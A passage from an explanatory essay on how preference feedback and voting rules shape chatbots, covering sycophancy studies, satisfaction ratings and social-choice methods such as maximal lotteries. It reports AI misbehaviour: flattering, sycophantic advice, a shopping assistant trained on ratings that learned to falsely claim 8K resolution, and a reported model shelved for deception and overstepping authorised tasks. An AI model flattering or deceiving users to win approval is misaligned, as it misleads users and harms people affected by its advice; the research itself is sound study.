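or zero if that is negative. In the antibiotics example the penalty is 0.2, which cancels the lead exactly and keeps agreement at 20%. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, the paper proves that this one changes the trained model least.

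It does not test the correction on a real model, though it cites earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. A company would need a program that reliably detects agreement, including agreement by tactful omission, and training might produce replies that fool the detector. The penalty also only keeps sycophancy at its starting level, so if Yang and colleagues are right that most of it is present before the preference stage, most of it would remain.

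Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the bias either, because the judge's marking criteria can also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model on judgements that emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the values emphasised and 36.9% with them suppressed, and the gap was still growing. The team had picked these values because it expected them to encourage flattery. For 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

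A more ambitious method also considers the people the user is talking about. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from prompts about personal conflicts. For each prompt, a language model lists people the advice could affect and picks three. If a researcher asks whether to let AI write their conference reviews, these might be the papers' authors, the area chair who oversees the reviews, and the researcher's partner. The model writes ten candidate replies, some of them from those people's points of view. It then simulates each person, and the user, accepting or vetoing each reply. Finally, it is trained to favour replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone vetoes.

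Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the simulated people's objections as limits on what the model may say to please the user, not as votes, partly so that a majority cannot overrule one person the advice would harm. They tested the method on four model families.

| Test | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice: difference from how often people endorse the user's action | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |
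| Stated intent to do harm: endorses it | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Conflicts in which Reddit users blamed the writer: sides with the writer | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| One conflict told by both sides: clears both | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |

The endorsement figures in the top two rows count only replies that took an explicit stance. The method also made such replies more common, raising their share from 16% to 86% when Qwen3-8B, one of the original models, replied to people who intended harm. Training a model to stay neutral worked much less well. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, the neutral model said the user's feelings were valid and did not mention the girlfriend's feelings.

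The training also led to some unfair criticism, with the model more often blaming people whom Reddit users had cleared. In the test with both sides of a conflict, however, it wrongly cleared both people about as often as it wrongly blamed both. The simulated objections may also reflect stereotypes in the model that generates them, and Reddit's verdicts are a debatable standard for advice to people in other cultures.

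Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured the trained models against other people's judgements and did not ask users which version they preferred. They cite research in which users rated sycophantic models as better and trusted them more, so the original model might well win an A/B test scored on approval.

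## Does a satisfied user mean a well-served user?

A satisfied user is often a well-served one, because people can usually tell whether a recipe worked or a formula gave the right total. Satisfaction is a much poorer guide when someone asks for personal advice. In experiments, people gave higher ratings to advice that left them less willing to make up after a quarrel, and the other person in the quarrel had no say in the rating.

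### Flattering advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the writer's behaviour or agreed with the forum, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the other experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss a real conflict of their own, for eight rounds, with a version of GPT-4o that took their side or one that did not.

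Participants then rated how right they had been, how willing they were to apologise or put things right, how good the answer was, and how likely they were to seek advice from the same source again. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery on each rating, on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair | Quality of answer | Would return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
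| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI adviser | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

A company that compared these chatbots by either ratings or whether users intended to return would pick the flattering one. The flattery also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault in their letters to the other person. Among those who had received approval, 50% did so, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

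A low rating doesn't show that bad advice had no effect. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its answer lower, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much flattery swayed the two groups.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, which is an important weakness of the experiments. They had no neutral baseline, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. For the live chats, they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty. Nobody in these chats knew who had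 really been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured intentions straight after one conversation and did not check whether any friendship recovered.

### Thumbs-up in ordinary use

People who use Claude in daily life show a similar pattern. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked at Anthropic, used AI to search more than 500,000 user-rated interactions for three risks: that Claude might give the user a distorted picture of reality, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and this held across subject areas.

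The thumbs-up applied to the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which part the user liked. A risky conversation may also have done no harm, so the researchers looked for signs of actual harm in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In about one conversation in 2,000, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in about one in 5,500, signs that the user had acted against their own values. These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

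The two kinds of harm would affect ratings differently. Some users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". A later rating might have reflected that regret. But most users who had adopted a conspiracy theory or another distorted belief kept believing it, so they would probably still have given the conversation a good rating a month later.

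### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies faced a version of this problem before chatbot companies did. In February 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting which a user would reply to, share or linger over. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether people wanted what this ranking gave them in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each of 806 US users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

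The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how much ratings normally vary), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about the other side. Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. An average over all tweets would have hidden the conflict between what people did and what they said they wanted.

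Ranking by stated wishes had its own bias. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted, anger fell. But the new order mostly removed tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side, and left about as much hostility towards opponents as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, and a full platform might have offered civil tweets from opponents that people would have welcomed.

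These results apply only partly to chatbots. A feed chooses among posts that strangers wrote, often to attract attention, whereas a chatbot answers a request, so its users have usually thought about what they want. Return visits to a chatbot resemble engagement on Twitter and could conflict with users' stated wishes in the same way. But a thumbs-up is already a stated wish, so the closer parallel to flattery is the reordered feed, in which people who said directly what they wanted still chose content that took their side.

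### Return visits

Return visits reflect even the views of people who never rate an answer, since people who find a chatbot useless will eventually stop using it. But people also return because their problem remains unsolved. Suppose users keep asking about a problem until the chatbot solves it. A model that succeeds on 80% of attempts gets 1.25 visits per problem on average, and a model that succeeds on 50% gets two, so the worse model gets 60% more visits. In practice many people would give up on the worse model, so a long test should reveal a very poor model, but it may not reveal one that is just good enough to keep people trying.

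Speed also affects some measures of use. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare chatbots. When answers took about 2.7 times as long, visitors were roughly two percentage points less likely to ask a second question. The study found no clear effect on whether they came back on another day that week. A company that measured conversation length could therefore mistake a faster model for a more helpful one. Counting returning users instead would make that mistake less likely.

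Dependence is harder to measure. *Characterizing the spiral* cites research by Moore and colleagues in which people had longer conversations with chatbots that endorsed their delusions. The endorsement may have kept them talking, or people with strong delusions may both talk for longer and receive more endorsement. A review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, treats emotional reliance among some heavy users as an observed risk, but calls the harm that researchers infer from companies' incentives to maximise engagement a hypothesis to test.

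A company could learn more from return visits by recording why people return. Someone who comes back with a new question has probably found the chatbot useful, but someone who asks for the ninth time whether their partner really loves them may need help that the chatbot isn't giving.

### Ratings given later

A later rating gives people time to find out whether the advice worked. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks users to rate a conversation immediately and again when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about holiday destinations. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, 44 hours apart on average.

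Participants changed their trust rating in 40 of those conversations, lowering it in 32 and raising it in eight. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy no longer applied. Another rated an answer about a school project as more accurate after reading several research papers.

This is weak evidence that ratings generally fall. Trust was the only one of five measures with a statistically significant change, at p = 0.045. If the measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time. Most of the recorded conversations were about homework. The questions also influenced the participants. One said that repeatedly answering them drew attention to how affirming the chatbot was.

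Ratings can also rise over time without any improvement in the answers. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent over successive sessions, whether or not it personalised its replies, but they did not rate the replies as any more or less appropriate. They may have learned to ask better questions or grown used to the chatbot.

A high early rating sometimes reflects a real benefit. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people see a breakup differently. When participants were asked if they would recommend their experience, the chatbot group's score was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for a control group that only completed surveys. A week later, 56% of the chatbot users who responded reported a sudden insight, compared with 23% of the controls, and the study found a lasting reduction in distress. A company that dismissed every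 high rating for emotional support as a response to flattery would lose useful evidence.

Surveying users later helps only if they learn something in the meantime. A buyer soon discovers that a television lacks a feature, but a man who takes a chatbot's advice not to apologise to a friend may notice only that the friend calls less often, and never connect the two. Surveys also miss the people who don't reply, and they may be the ones the advice served worst.

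### Judgement after reflection

Asking people to think harder about an answer does not solve this. Cheng and colleagues had participants write down their impression of the adviser before rating it, but they still rated the flattering one higher, and many called it "objective" or "fair". To judge better, users need information they lack, such as the other person's side of the story or the likely result of following the advice.

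In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the likely result. They trained small language models as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the customers. The assistant could see what three products offered, but the customer had to ask. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the feature they needed scored −1. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so someone who paid $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

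When customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, training on those ratings raised satisfaction but drove the average score below zero, meaning the customers would have been better off buying nothing. One assistant learned to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers rated the assistant after seeing what they had bought, training raised both satisfaction and the score.

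This works because an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant can raise those expectations by lying, but it can't change the product itself. The simulated outcome may be wrong, but if the assistant can't influence the errors, it gains nothing by making false promises. Liang and colleagues also tested the trained assistants on real people, who made better purchases and were more satisfied with the version trained on hindsight.

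Shopping advice is easy to rate because a product either has a feature or lacks it. A company that wanted to rate divorce advice the same way would have to simulate years of someone's life, and its assumptions about what makes a good life would affect the rating.

People may also find it easier to value a warning when it concerns somebody else's mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters in Anthropic's HH dataset favoured the more agreeable reply by 12.5 percentage points when little was at stake, but by only 2.9 when a lot was. Among Chatbot Arena's voters, the preference for agreement grew with the stakes. The HH raters were paid workers who only imagined having asked the questions, though that is not the only difference between the datasets.

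### Task outcomes

The most direct evidence of benefit is what happens afterwards, such as whether the code runs or the tenant gets the deposit back. Checking outcomes works well for tasks with a clear goal and a quick result, but it takes a lot of data when luck plays a large part. Suppose better advice raises the share of job seekers who find work within three months from 50% to 55%. A company would have to follow about 1,600 people given each kind of advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

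To find out whether its advice had worked, a chatbot company would have to know a lot about its users' lives. Gebreegziabher and colleagues designed their extension to store browsing records on the user's own computer and to ask permission before sharing the records for any particular period. A company that tracked people's jobs, health and marriages would learn more about whether they had benefited, but many users would reasonably object.

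Someone also has to decide which outcome counts as success. The shopping score covers only one required feature and the price, so it doesn't account for a customer who would happily pay more for a quieter machine. More apologies after a quarrel are an improvement only if the people who apologise did something wrong.

### The people nobody asks

All of these signals come from users or from what happens to them. If a chatbot tells a woman that her sister is a narcissist, only the woman can rate the answer. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorted beliefs were most often about the thoughts and motives of people outside the conversation. Claude also labelled users' partners "toxic" or "abusive" after hearing only one side. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

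Chatbots can easily back both sides in this way. *When the market asks no price* cites a benchmark called ELEPHANT, on which language models affirmed both parties in 48% of moral conflicts. Suppose each of the two flatmates who fell out over the washing-up gains 1 when their own chatbot takes their side, but loses 3 when the other's chatbot sides with the other, who then refuses to compromise. Each is better off by 1 with the flattering model, whatever the other uses, so both give it a thumbs-up. But both end up 2 worse off than if neither had used it.

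Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Choosing by approval leaves both flatmates worse off, even though everyone affected is a user and everyone votes. They would choose the honest model if the company asked which model they both should get, because the flattering model leaves each of them at −2 and the honest one leaves each at 0. People who rate an answer judge what it does for them, rather than what a chatbot should do for everyone.

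Even that second kind of vote would leave out people who never use the chatbot, such as a teacher who has to mark essays that students wrote with it.

### Standards other than preference

Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that preferences should not be the ultimate standard for AI systems. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences capture too little of what people value and that people's values can't always be compared on a single scale. They propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate them. We already judge doctors partly in this way, and consider it bad medicine to prescribe antibiotics for every cold even if patients are delighted.

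Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that an AI system should do more than follow the user's intentions or be "helpful, honest and harmless", because neither standard justifies its behaviour to everyone it affects. They want AI systems to follow principles that come out of a fair process and treat people's claims fairly. By this standard, the sister in the earlier example has never used the chatbot but could still object to its verdict. The chatbot also failed by a standard based on roles, because a competent adviser would have asked for her side of the story.

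Companies already limit the influence of user preferences by writing specifications such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now train models partly on data generated from such documents, though human feedback remains central. Writing down an aim does not guarantee that a model will meet it. The same researchers tested a reward model that its developers had explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it still sometimes gave higher scores to answers that carried more risk for the user's own judgement.

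Companies can also block a launch over a model's behaviour, as OpenAI promised to do after its flattering update of April 2025. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Users may well give a thumbs-up to a model that deceives them, so OpenAI could not have relied on an A/B test of approval to make this decision.

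### Who decides instead?

One objection is that overriding users' choices is paternalistic. Adults are entitled to ask for encouragement, take bad advice and prefer a cheerful chatbot to a wise one. A developer that overrules them may also be wrong about what is good for them, and it gains power over hundreds of millions of people who can't vote it out. Sharma and colleagues share some of this concern, arguing that people must discover their own values and that an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs risks disempowering them, even when the aim is to help them. They also acknowledge that people who rate such conversations highly may really want to defer to the AI.

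This objection is strongest when users know the facts and bear the consequences themselves. For example, a chatbot should encourage a runner who wants to be cheered on before a marathon. The objection is much weaker against a rule that forbids false claims, because the customer who asked for an 8K television wanted one, and an honest answer serves that wish. It doesn't apply to the sister at all, since a user can't consent to harm on someone else's behalf. Using thumbs ratings also doesn't keep the developer out of the decision, because the developer chose that measure.

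One response to the remaining worry about the developer's power is to let the public help write the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. The researchers turned the principles with broad support into a *constitution*, a written list of rules for training a model. They trained one model on this list and another on Anthropic's own list, which overlapped with the public's by about half. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in tests than the other model and did about as well at language and mathematics.

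A process like this can include people who never use the chatbot, and participants are asked which rules everyone should live with, the question on which the flatmates would agree. It still has the difficulties of voting. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences, and that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict. The company also keeps a good deal of control. Anthropic and its partner chose whom to invite and how to turn the votes into rules, and Anthropic later took one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, into the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

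## Which rules for picking one model treat users better?

If a company knows only how people vote, the maximal lottery is the rule that best protects users' average benefit. It picks a model at random, with odds calculated from the votes. In practice it often picks the model that beats every other by majority vote, so it doesn't help a minority that keeps losing. The rules that do protect minorities require data on how much each user gains from each model, which votes don't provide.

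### Six rules on one set of numbers

Suppose a company must choose one of three models for all 100 of its users, and knows how much each user would benefit from each model on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Users | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 casual users | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 30 lawyers | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 screen-reader users | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Six rules then choose as follows.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C | Choice |
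|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda rule (average share of wins) | 60% | 65% | 25% | B |
| Average benefit | 7.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 | A |
| Benefit of the worst-off group | 1 | 3 | 5 | C |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.5 | B |
| Maximal lottery (chance of being chosen) | 100% | 0% | 0% | A |

Model A wins both its majority contests by 60 to 40. It also has the highest average benefit, but only because casual users like it so much. If their benefit from it were 9 instead of 10, its average would fall to 6.4 and B would have the highest average, although nobody would vote differently.

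As in an earlier example, the Borda rule puts the majority's favourite, A, second. It picks B here because 90 of the 100 users prefer B to C. This helps the lawyers, who get 7 instead of 3, and the screen-reader users, who get 3 instead of 1. But that is partly luck, because the Borda rule uses only users' rankings and would pick B even if A were only slightly worse for both groups.

*Nash welfare* is the product of everyone's benefits. The table gives its hundredth root, the geometric mean, which is easier to read. Multiplying makes a rise from 1 to 2 count as much as a rise from 5 to 10, so the rule gives extra weight to people a model serves badly. In the earlier example from Halpern and colleagues, this rule ranks an answer worth 2 to everyone above one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest.

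Nash welfare partly avoids the need for a common unit for different people's benefits. Tripling every number in the lawyers' row multiplies all three products by the same amount, so B still wins. The same change would switch the winner on average benefit from A to B. But Nash welfare depends on where zero is. If having any chatbot at all were worth another 20 points to everyone, A would win, because raising a score from 1 to 3 triples the product, while raising it from 21 to 23 increases the product by only about 10%. A company using this rule would have to decide what counts as no benefit.

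### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF*, a training method proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, applies the worst-off rule to language models. As Gölz and colleagues describe this family of methods, developers group people with similar preferences, fit a reward model to each group, and train the language model to raise the lowest group's reward.

In the example, choosing C instead of A raises the screen-reader users' score from 1 to 7 and lowers the average by 1.5. The rule ignores how much the other groups lose. If C scored only 3.1 with the casual users and the lawyers, it would still beat B, which scores 7 with both, because B's lowest score is 3.

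The result also depends on how the company divides its users. Suppose it puts the lawyers and the screen-reader users into one group of 40. That group averages 2.5 from A, 6 from B and 6.25 from C. The lowest group average is then 2.5 under A, 6 under B and 5 under C, where a different group is worst off. Model B now wins, and the 10 people the rule was meant to protect get 3 instead of 7.

Fu and colleagues write that no universally accepted rule for dividing users into groups exists, so they began with an arbitrary cut-off in people's ratings. They trained one model for the majority and one for the minority, moved each user to whichever model predicted that user's conversations better, retrained both, and repeated this ten times. This avoids asking people about their background, but a group that is easy to predict separately is not necessarily one that a chatbot serves badly.

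In a small group, a win rate based on 50 votes can easily be 14 percentage points too high or too low. The more small groups a company adds, the more likely the lowest score comes from bad luck, and a rule that acts on the lowest score will then respond to random error.

Comparing scores between clusters is difficult even with plenty of data. Pairwise votes determine only the differences between a cluster's scores for different models, so developers must choose a zero point for each cluster. Their choice can decide which cluster looks worst off. A group that gives low ratings to everything can also dominate the outcome, even if no available model would help it much.

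One way to deal with hard-to-please groups is to measure how far each group's satisfaction falls short of what its favourite model would give it. In the example, the largest shortfall is 6 points under A, 4 under B and 5 under C, so B wins. A group can no longer control the result just by being dissatisfied with every model.

### The maximal lottery as a game

Majority contests and the Borda rule need only votes, and so does the maximal lottery, which social choice theorists have studied since the 1960s. It is the best strategy in a two-player game. Each player secretly names a model, and the player whose model wins the majority contest between the two scores its margin of victory. If a player always names the same model, the opponent can win by naming any model that defeats it, so when there is no Condorcet winner the player has to choose at random among several models.

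The 23 voters in Conitzer and colleagues' example prefer A to B by 1 vote, B to C by 3 votes and C to A by 7 votes. The best strategy is to name A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. If the opponent names A, the player loses by 1 vote with probability 7/11 and wins by 7 votes with probability 1/11, which averages to zero. The average is also zero if the opponent names B or C. In a cycle of three, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

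Such a strategy always exists, and no single model or other mixture can beat it on average. Adding an exact copy of a model does not help that model, because the two share the original's probability. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the lottery, however small the difference.

A small change in the votes can also change the odds a lot. If one of the 23 voters switches from preferring A to preferring B, B beats both rivals and its probability rises from 64% to 100%. A company could draw lots once for everybody or separately for each user. Every user faces the same odds either way, but a single draw may leave all users with C, which had only a 9% chance under the original votes.

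*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model on the same principle. Developers fit a preference model that takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer each. Because it compares answers in pairs instead of giving each a single score, as a reward model does, it can represent a cycle. The language model and another version of it then answer the same prompt, the preference model predicts which answer people would prefer, and training makes the winning answers more likely. The goal is a model that no other model would beat more than half the time. If people's preferences among three kinds of answer formed the cycle above, the ideal model would write all three, in the lottery's proportions.

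Developers add the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* cites this penalty's effect on the rule's properties as a reason to prefer Nash learning to standard RLHF.

Neither the lottery nor the training method helps a minority that faces a consistent majority. If A beats every other model, even by 51 to 49, the lottery picks A every time. In the first example, the 40 lawyers and screen-reader users get the same model that a majority vote would have given them. The lottery picks at random only when the majority's preferences are circular, so a 40% minority does not get its favourite model 40% of the time, even though the word "lottery" might suggest it.

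### What votes can guarantee

Gölz and colleagues measured how much average benefit these rules can lose. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average benefit and the average a rule delivers. They put each user's benefits on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumed that each user's votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with each score equal to the benefit multiplied by η (eta). Their results depend on η, which is larger when people more consistently choose what is better for them. At η = 0 people choose at random, and at very large η they always pick what benefits them more, even if the difference is tiny.

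The worst-case loss for a maximal lottery is exactly

(η / 2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The Borda rule, which standard RLHF follows when it has no penalty, can lose more. Its worst case is at least about η for large η, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it is never more than the square of the lottery's figure, or roughly η²/4. The exact value is unknown.

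| η | How often people pick a model worth 0 over one worth 1 | Maximal lottery | Borda rule, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

At η = 4.6, the maximal lottery gives users at least about 43% of the best possible average. Gölz and colleagues call that "quite reasonable" for a worst case.

The maximal lottery's guarantee follows from how votes vary with benefit. At η = 4.6, a very weak preference wins votes at a rate of 1.15 per unit of benefit, while the strongest possible preference, worth a whole unit, wins only 0.49. Many weak preferences can therefore outvote strong ones worth up to 2.34 times as much in total. The lottery at least ties in votes with the model that has the highest average benefit, so its own average can be lower by at most this factor. The Borda rule compares models only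 by their records against all the others, so the error can occur twice.

No rule can do better in the worst case if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose there are many models and η is 4.6. Ten per cent of users get 1 from model A and nothing from any other. The remaining 90% get nothing from A and 0.048 from each of the others. Every contest then splits 50–50, including those with A, where the minority's strong preference for it balances the majority's weak preference against it. Model A has an average benefit of 0.1 and the others about 0.043, but the votes don't show which model is A, so any rule has to guess.

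Gölz and colleagues found a much larger gap between Nash learning and RLHF under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but RLHF's worst-case loss can grow exponentially with η. In their example, raters mostly see comparisons with an answer that the starting model almost never writes. Fitting these comparisons well makes the reward model misjudge the two answers that the trained model will choose between.

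*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original paper, makes this result look less alarming. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the starting model writes. When the two match, a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores has a worst-case loss proportional to η, as Nash learning does, though possibly with a larger constant. When they differ, the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, according to the paper's conference summary. Developers should be close to the matched case if they collect comparisons between their current model's own answers, but may not be if they reuse ratings of older models or of a competitor's.

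The bounds also apply to leaderboards, which fit the same kind of scores. Gölz and colleagues show that the top-ranked model's average benefit could be about η times lower than that of another model on the list, and that the gap has no limit if some pairs of models appear much more often than others. Arena does compare some pairs far more often, but it weights the votes to even this out, which should remove most of that second risk.

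Such bounds describe only the worst case and do not show who loses. In the first example, the maximal lottery picks A, the model with the highest average benefit, so it loses no average benefit. But the screen-reader users get a benefit of only 1 from A, when another model would have given them 7.

### Maximal lotteries on real votes

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the maximal lottery for votes from LMArena put all its weight on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This result is probably common, since each of the seven sets of votes that Gharat and colleagues examined had a Condorcet winner, which the lottery would have chosen outright.

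Khalaf and colleagues then designed a *robust lottery*, which applies to votes the idea of protecting the worst-off group. They divided voters into four groups by the language of their prompts, the only information about voters in the data. The robust lottery is the mixture of models whose lowest win rate, in any group and against any rival, is as high as possible. It put weight on four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

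The researchers tested the mixtures on the 20% of votes they had set aside. Giving more protection to the worst-off group raised its win rate and slightly lowered the win rates of the best-served groups. The gap between results on the votes used to compute the lottery and those on the test votes also shrank, from about 6% to 2%. This is decent evidence that the language groups differ in ways that carry over to new votes.

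Their other evidence of disagreement is weaker, partly because they picked out the five pairs of models that divided the languages most. For those pairs, two randomly drawn language groups preferred different models 42–47% of the time, but chance alone would produce a rate near 50% if the two models were evenly matched.

A robust lottery protects only the groups that someone has defined. If model A beats every rival by 60 to 40 in each of the four language groups, then by Khalaf and colleagues' theorem, the robust lottery picks A every time. The 40% in each language who prefer another model never get it, because they are not a majority in any group.

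Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the effect on subgroups directly, using 3,369 people's actual ratings of four coffees. They turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison. Nash learning then produced a single mixture of coffees for everybody, with a limit on how far it could differ from an equal chance of each. They checked six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups based on age, coffee expertise and having children.

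In the second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different characters. The table compares the worst-served group's results. A figure of 1.28 means the best single mixture for that group would have given it 28% more benefit.

| Method | Coffee ratings | AI-generated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, one mixture for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
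| Equal chance of each option | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Separate mixtures for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

In the coffee example, the worst-served group did better under completely random choice than under Nash learning, which raised benefit for the population as a whole but lowered it for several groups. In the example about the sky, random choice did worst, partly because two of the six answers were wrong. A rule that follows the majority is therefore most useful when some options are bad, and least fair when all the options are acceptable and people's tastes differ.

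Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data, and picked some for their unusual preferences. The figures show what can happen to such groups but not how a typical group fares. Neither experiment involved training a language model, so it is still unknown how large the differences would be in a finished chatbot.

### What more information buys

A company can get around the limits of one vote per person by asking each person to repeat the same comparison. In the example where every contest split 50–50, suppose each person compares A with the same rival three times. About 17.7% would pick A every time, and 15.3% would pick the rival every time. The difference shows that A's supporters feel more strongly. If nobody cared either way, both figures would be 12.5%. Two comparisons per person would show that some people have strong preferences here,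 but not which model those people prefer.

The company also needs a rule that uses each person's answers together. Gölz and colleagues prove that having each person make more comparisons doesn't change the worst case for either the Borda rule or maximal lotteries, because both rules use only the totals for each pair.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many repeated comparisons a company needs to rank models correctly by average benefit when the smallest gap between two models is Δ. A context is one person doing one task.

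The obvious method estimates each person's strength of preference from their repeated votes and averages the estimates. It can need a number of repeated votes per person proportional to 1/Δ² in every context, and recruiting more people does not help because averaging does not remove the bias in the estimates. If someone's true preference is as strong as the scale allows, chance can push their estimate down but not up, so the average comes out too low.

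Aiyer and Shao give three methods that correct the bias using a number of repeats proportional to log(1/Δ), and they prove that no method can do better. For a gap Δ of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, 1/Δ² is 10,000 and log(1/Δ) is about 5, though the actual numbers of repeats also depend on constants the theory doesn't specify. One method draws the number of repeats at random and gives extra weight to the rare long series. It usually makes only a few comparisons, so the average number of repeats per context stays constant however small the gap is.

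The theory assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent, but people remember what they chose. A company could wait a few days between repeats or show new answers from the same two models, but new answers would also bring new reasons to prefer one. Repeats are also scarce at present. Aiyer and Shao note that the January 2024 data from Chatbot Arena contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

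Halpern and colleagues survey several cheaper ways to learn more:

- Under certain assumptions about how answers' features affect people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of rater there are and how common each type is. A company could then apply Nash welfare, the worst-off rule or any other standard.
- Asking people to pick the best of three answers can provide almost complete information about how preferences vary, again under certain assumptions. A single pairwise vote says nothing about how a person's taste on one pair goes with their taste on another, and a choice from three does.
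- Response times, which may reveal strength of preference, cost nothing to collect, but a quick click can also come from a careless rater or a short answer.

All of these methods assume that people choose in a particular way, and the estimates will be off if real users choose differently. Even if the company knew the benefits in the first example exactly, it would still have to choose between A, B and C, because data can't settle that choice.

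### Strategic rating

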